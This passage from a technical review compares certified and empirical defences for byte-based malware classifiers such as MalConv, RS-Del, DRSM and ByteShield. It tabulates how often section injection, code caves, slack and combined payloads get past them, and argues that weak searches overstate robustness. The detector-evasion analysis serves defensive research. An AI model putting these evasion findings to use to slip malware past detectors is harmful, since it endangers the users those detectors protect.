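Gibert and colleagues attacked the complete detector instead of its base classifier. They used a genetic search, which makes random changes to the added bytes, submits the altered files, and builds on those with the lowest malware scores.

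They compared window voting with two randomized detectors. One is random deletion at a rate of 3 per cent, which gives almost no certificate. The other is random byte ablation, which Gibert, Zizzo and Le introduced in 2023. It replaces each byte with a padding token with a probability of 20 per cent, then takes a majority vote over 20 copies. Random byte ablation has no certificate, and Levine and Feizi's proof for hidden bytes wouldn't supply one at this rate, because a byte overwritten by an attacker would still be visible in about 80 per cent of the copies.

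The table shows the share of the 500 files that each MalConv detector still caught. Certified accuracy is in brackets.

| Attack | Undefended | Random ablation | Random deletion (3%) | Window voting, w = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Append and slack, 10,000 bytes | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% (95.4%) |
| Shift, 4,096 bytes | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% (96.6%) |
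| Section injection, ten sections | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% (93.4%) |
| Code caves | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% (90.4%) |
| Combined attack | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) |

The combined attack shifts the sections, enlarges the gaps between them, adds five sections of benign content and appends 10,000 bytes. Under this attack, window voting caught 85.2 per cent of the malware, compared with 66 per cent for random deletion and 33 per cent for the undefended model.

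Random ablation did little for MalConv against the attacks that add the most content. Each ablated copy still shows about 80 per cent of the added bytes, so they can influence every vote. With window voting, most windows contain none of them. Light random deletion has the same weakness as ablation in principle, yet it did much better against section injection. Gibert and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but even a few deletions shift the later bytes to new positions, so training on such copies may have made the network less dependent on exact positions.

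The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy limits how much more damage a better attack could do. Against the shift attack, window voting has no gap, so no other choice of 4,096 bytes could lower its accuracy further, as long as the certificate covers the header changes. Against code caves, the gap is 5.6 points, or 28 files that were still classified correctly but might not be under a stronger attack. All these certificates use the uncorrected margin for added content, so the true certified figures may be slightly lower.

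### Cases where smoothing didn't help

Window voting barely changed MalConvGCT's detection rate under section injection. The undefended network caught 93.8 per cent of the malware, while the smoothed version caught 93.0 per cent with 2,048-byte windows and 94.6 per cent with 512-byte windows. MalConvGCT can suppress parts of the file before it makes a decision, which may already stop added sections from dominating the result. Both randomized detectors did better, catching about 97 per cent.

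Undefended AvastConv slightly outperformed its smoothed version against 10,000 appended and slack bytes, by 93.6 to 93.0 per cent. The gap was larger for the randomized detectors. Under the combined attack, MalConvGCT caught 81.0 per cent of the malware without a defence, but only 75.2 per cent with random ablation and 66.8 per cent with random deletion.

### RS-Del against six attacks

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del against six attacks, two of which were white-box and black-box versions of code displacement. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file, for up to 200 rounds, and counted it as successful if any run evaded detection. Before the attacks, they set every detector to flag 0.5 per cent of the benign files in the validation set, so a detector couldn't do well just by flagging more files.

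The deletion rate was 97 per cent, and RS-Del classified each file by a vote over 100 copies instead of the usual 1,000 to save time. The table gives the attacks' success rates on malware that the detector had caught before the attack.

| Attack | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code displacement, white-box | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
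| Slack, white-box | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| DOS header, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Code displacement, black-box | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Section injection, black-box | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

On VTFeed, RS-Del cut the success rate of white-box code displacement, an attack that edits thousands of bytes, by about 20 percentage points. Three quarters of the attacked malware still evaded detection.

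RS-Del did worse than the undefended model against the slack attack on Sleipnir2 and against section injection on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two attacks add or alter so many bytes that they obscure the malicious signal. The file sizes support this for section injection. If an attacker adds 2.10 MB to a 240 KB program, roughly the median length in Sleipnir2, the added content makes up about nine tenths of the file, and still about nine tenths of each copy after RS-Del deletes bytes at random.

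In this test, only the attack on header fields can fall within the certificates, although Huang and colleagues write that both header attacks tend to. The DOS header attack changes 58 bytes, and at a deletion rate of 97 per cent the certified radius can't exceed 22. RS-Del would need a rate of 99 per cent to cover that attack. The two attacks hardly ever fooled even the undefended model, so neither was much of a threat here.

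The RS-Del paper also tested RS-Del on malware prepared against the undefended MalConv. Code displacement and slack, which had been the most successful white-box attacks, worked on less than 3 per cent of the files, so an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing would gain little from them. But on Sleipnir2, section injection files prepared against MalConv evaded RS-Del 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for those prepared against RS-Del itself.

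An attacker who can target RS-Del directly can also submit the transferred files, so the direct attack should never be the weaker of the two. Its 54.1 per cent result must therefore reflect a poor search. Against the transferred files, both detectors fail on about 99 per cent of the malware, so RS-Del's apparent advantage over the undefended model disappears.

### How demanding the tests were

Gibert and colleagues' combined attack has a similar problem. It adds content in more places than the code-caves attack, but it did less damage to all three undefended networks:

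| Undefended network | Malware caught after code caves | Malware caught after the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| MalConvGCT | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| AvastConv | 20.6% | 31.2% |

The search probably stopped too early. It kept ten candidates at a time for at most 50 steps, which gave it about 500 trials to choose many thousands of bytes. A longer search might lower the 85.2 per cent for window voting, but not below a valid certified figure.

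Saha and colleagues' version of section injection was also weak. It got only 24 per cent of the malware past the undefended MalConv, whereas Huang and colleagues reached 76.2 and 99.2 per cent with the same kind of attack and network. Saha and colleagues showed the attacker only the final verdict, not a score, which makes the search harder. DRSM's success against this attack is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a better one.

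The white-box tests on DRSM have another weakness. Attackers use gradients to find changes that lower a detector's score, but a majority vote has no gradient, so Saha and colleagues calculated gradients for the base classifier instead. This can waste effort on windows whose votes the attacker doesn't need. Someone attacking the vote as a whole would concentrate on the windows that are easiest to flip and stop once they had flipped enough to change the majority.

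Huang and colleagues adapted their white-box attacks to the vote. They averaged the copies' scores instead of counting verdicts, which gives a usable gradient, and they applied the deletions after the network turned the bytes into vectors. The attacker could then calculate how a change to the original file would affect all the sampled copies together. This makes the code-displacement result for RS-Del more convincing than the corresponding result for DRSM, although RS-Del did much worse than DRSM.

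Gradient attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Saha and colleagues noticed that appending bytes didn't work on some malware that MalConv scored at exactly 1.0. At such an extreme score, the gradient can be too small to follow. Small gradients may also have weakened the slack attack on Huang and colleagues' undefended model, which would make RS-Del look worse by comparison on Sleipnir2 than it is.

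The size of the payload matters more against window voting than the quality of the search, because detection falls sharply once the payload is as large as the file. Gibert and colleagues could still certify 93.4 per cent of the files under section injection, so most of their payloads must have been far smaller than the intended limit of twice the original file's size. The high figures in the main comparison therefore apply to attackers who add fairly little to the file.

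Window voting may also have benefited from a looser threshold, since the chunk-based MalConv probably flags far more benign files than the undefended model. Lowering the undefended model's threshold to produce as many false alarms would have made that model harder to evade too.

A 2026 test by Giri and colleagues is even less informative about attackers, because it measures tolerance of random noise rather than resistance to someone searching for a way to evade the detector. They corrupted random bytes in the test files and compared an ordinary MalConv with their smoothed version, which adds noise to the byte vectors. With 10 per cent of the bytes corrupted, the smoothed version was 98.56 per cent accurate. The ordinary model fell to 65.54 per cent at 40 per cent corruption, because it called nearly everything malware. An attacker wants malware to be called benign, and most programs wouldn't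 run with that much random damage.

### ByteShield

Large payloads are still the main weakness of both kinds of smoothing. In response, Gibert and Manya (2025) propose another defence, *ByteShield*, which makes several masked versions of a file, classifies each one separately and compares the votes with a threshold.

A low threshold could make malware harder to disguise, as it does for RS-Del. If a few malware votes are enough, the detector can still flag a file when only a few masked versions hide most of the adversarial payload and leave the malicious code visible. But a low threshold may also cause more false alarms.

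Masking and voting provide a certificate only with a proof that the votes on enough masked versions stay the same wherever the attacker puts a payload of a given size. Without that proof, a defender should treat ByteShield as an empirical defence and test it with payloads larger than the original program.
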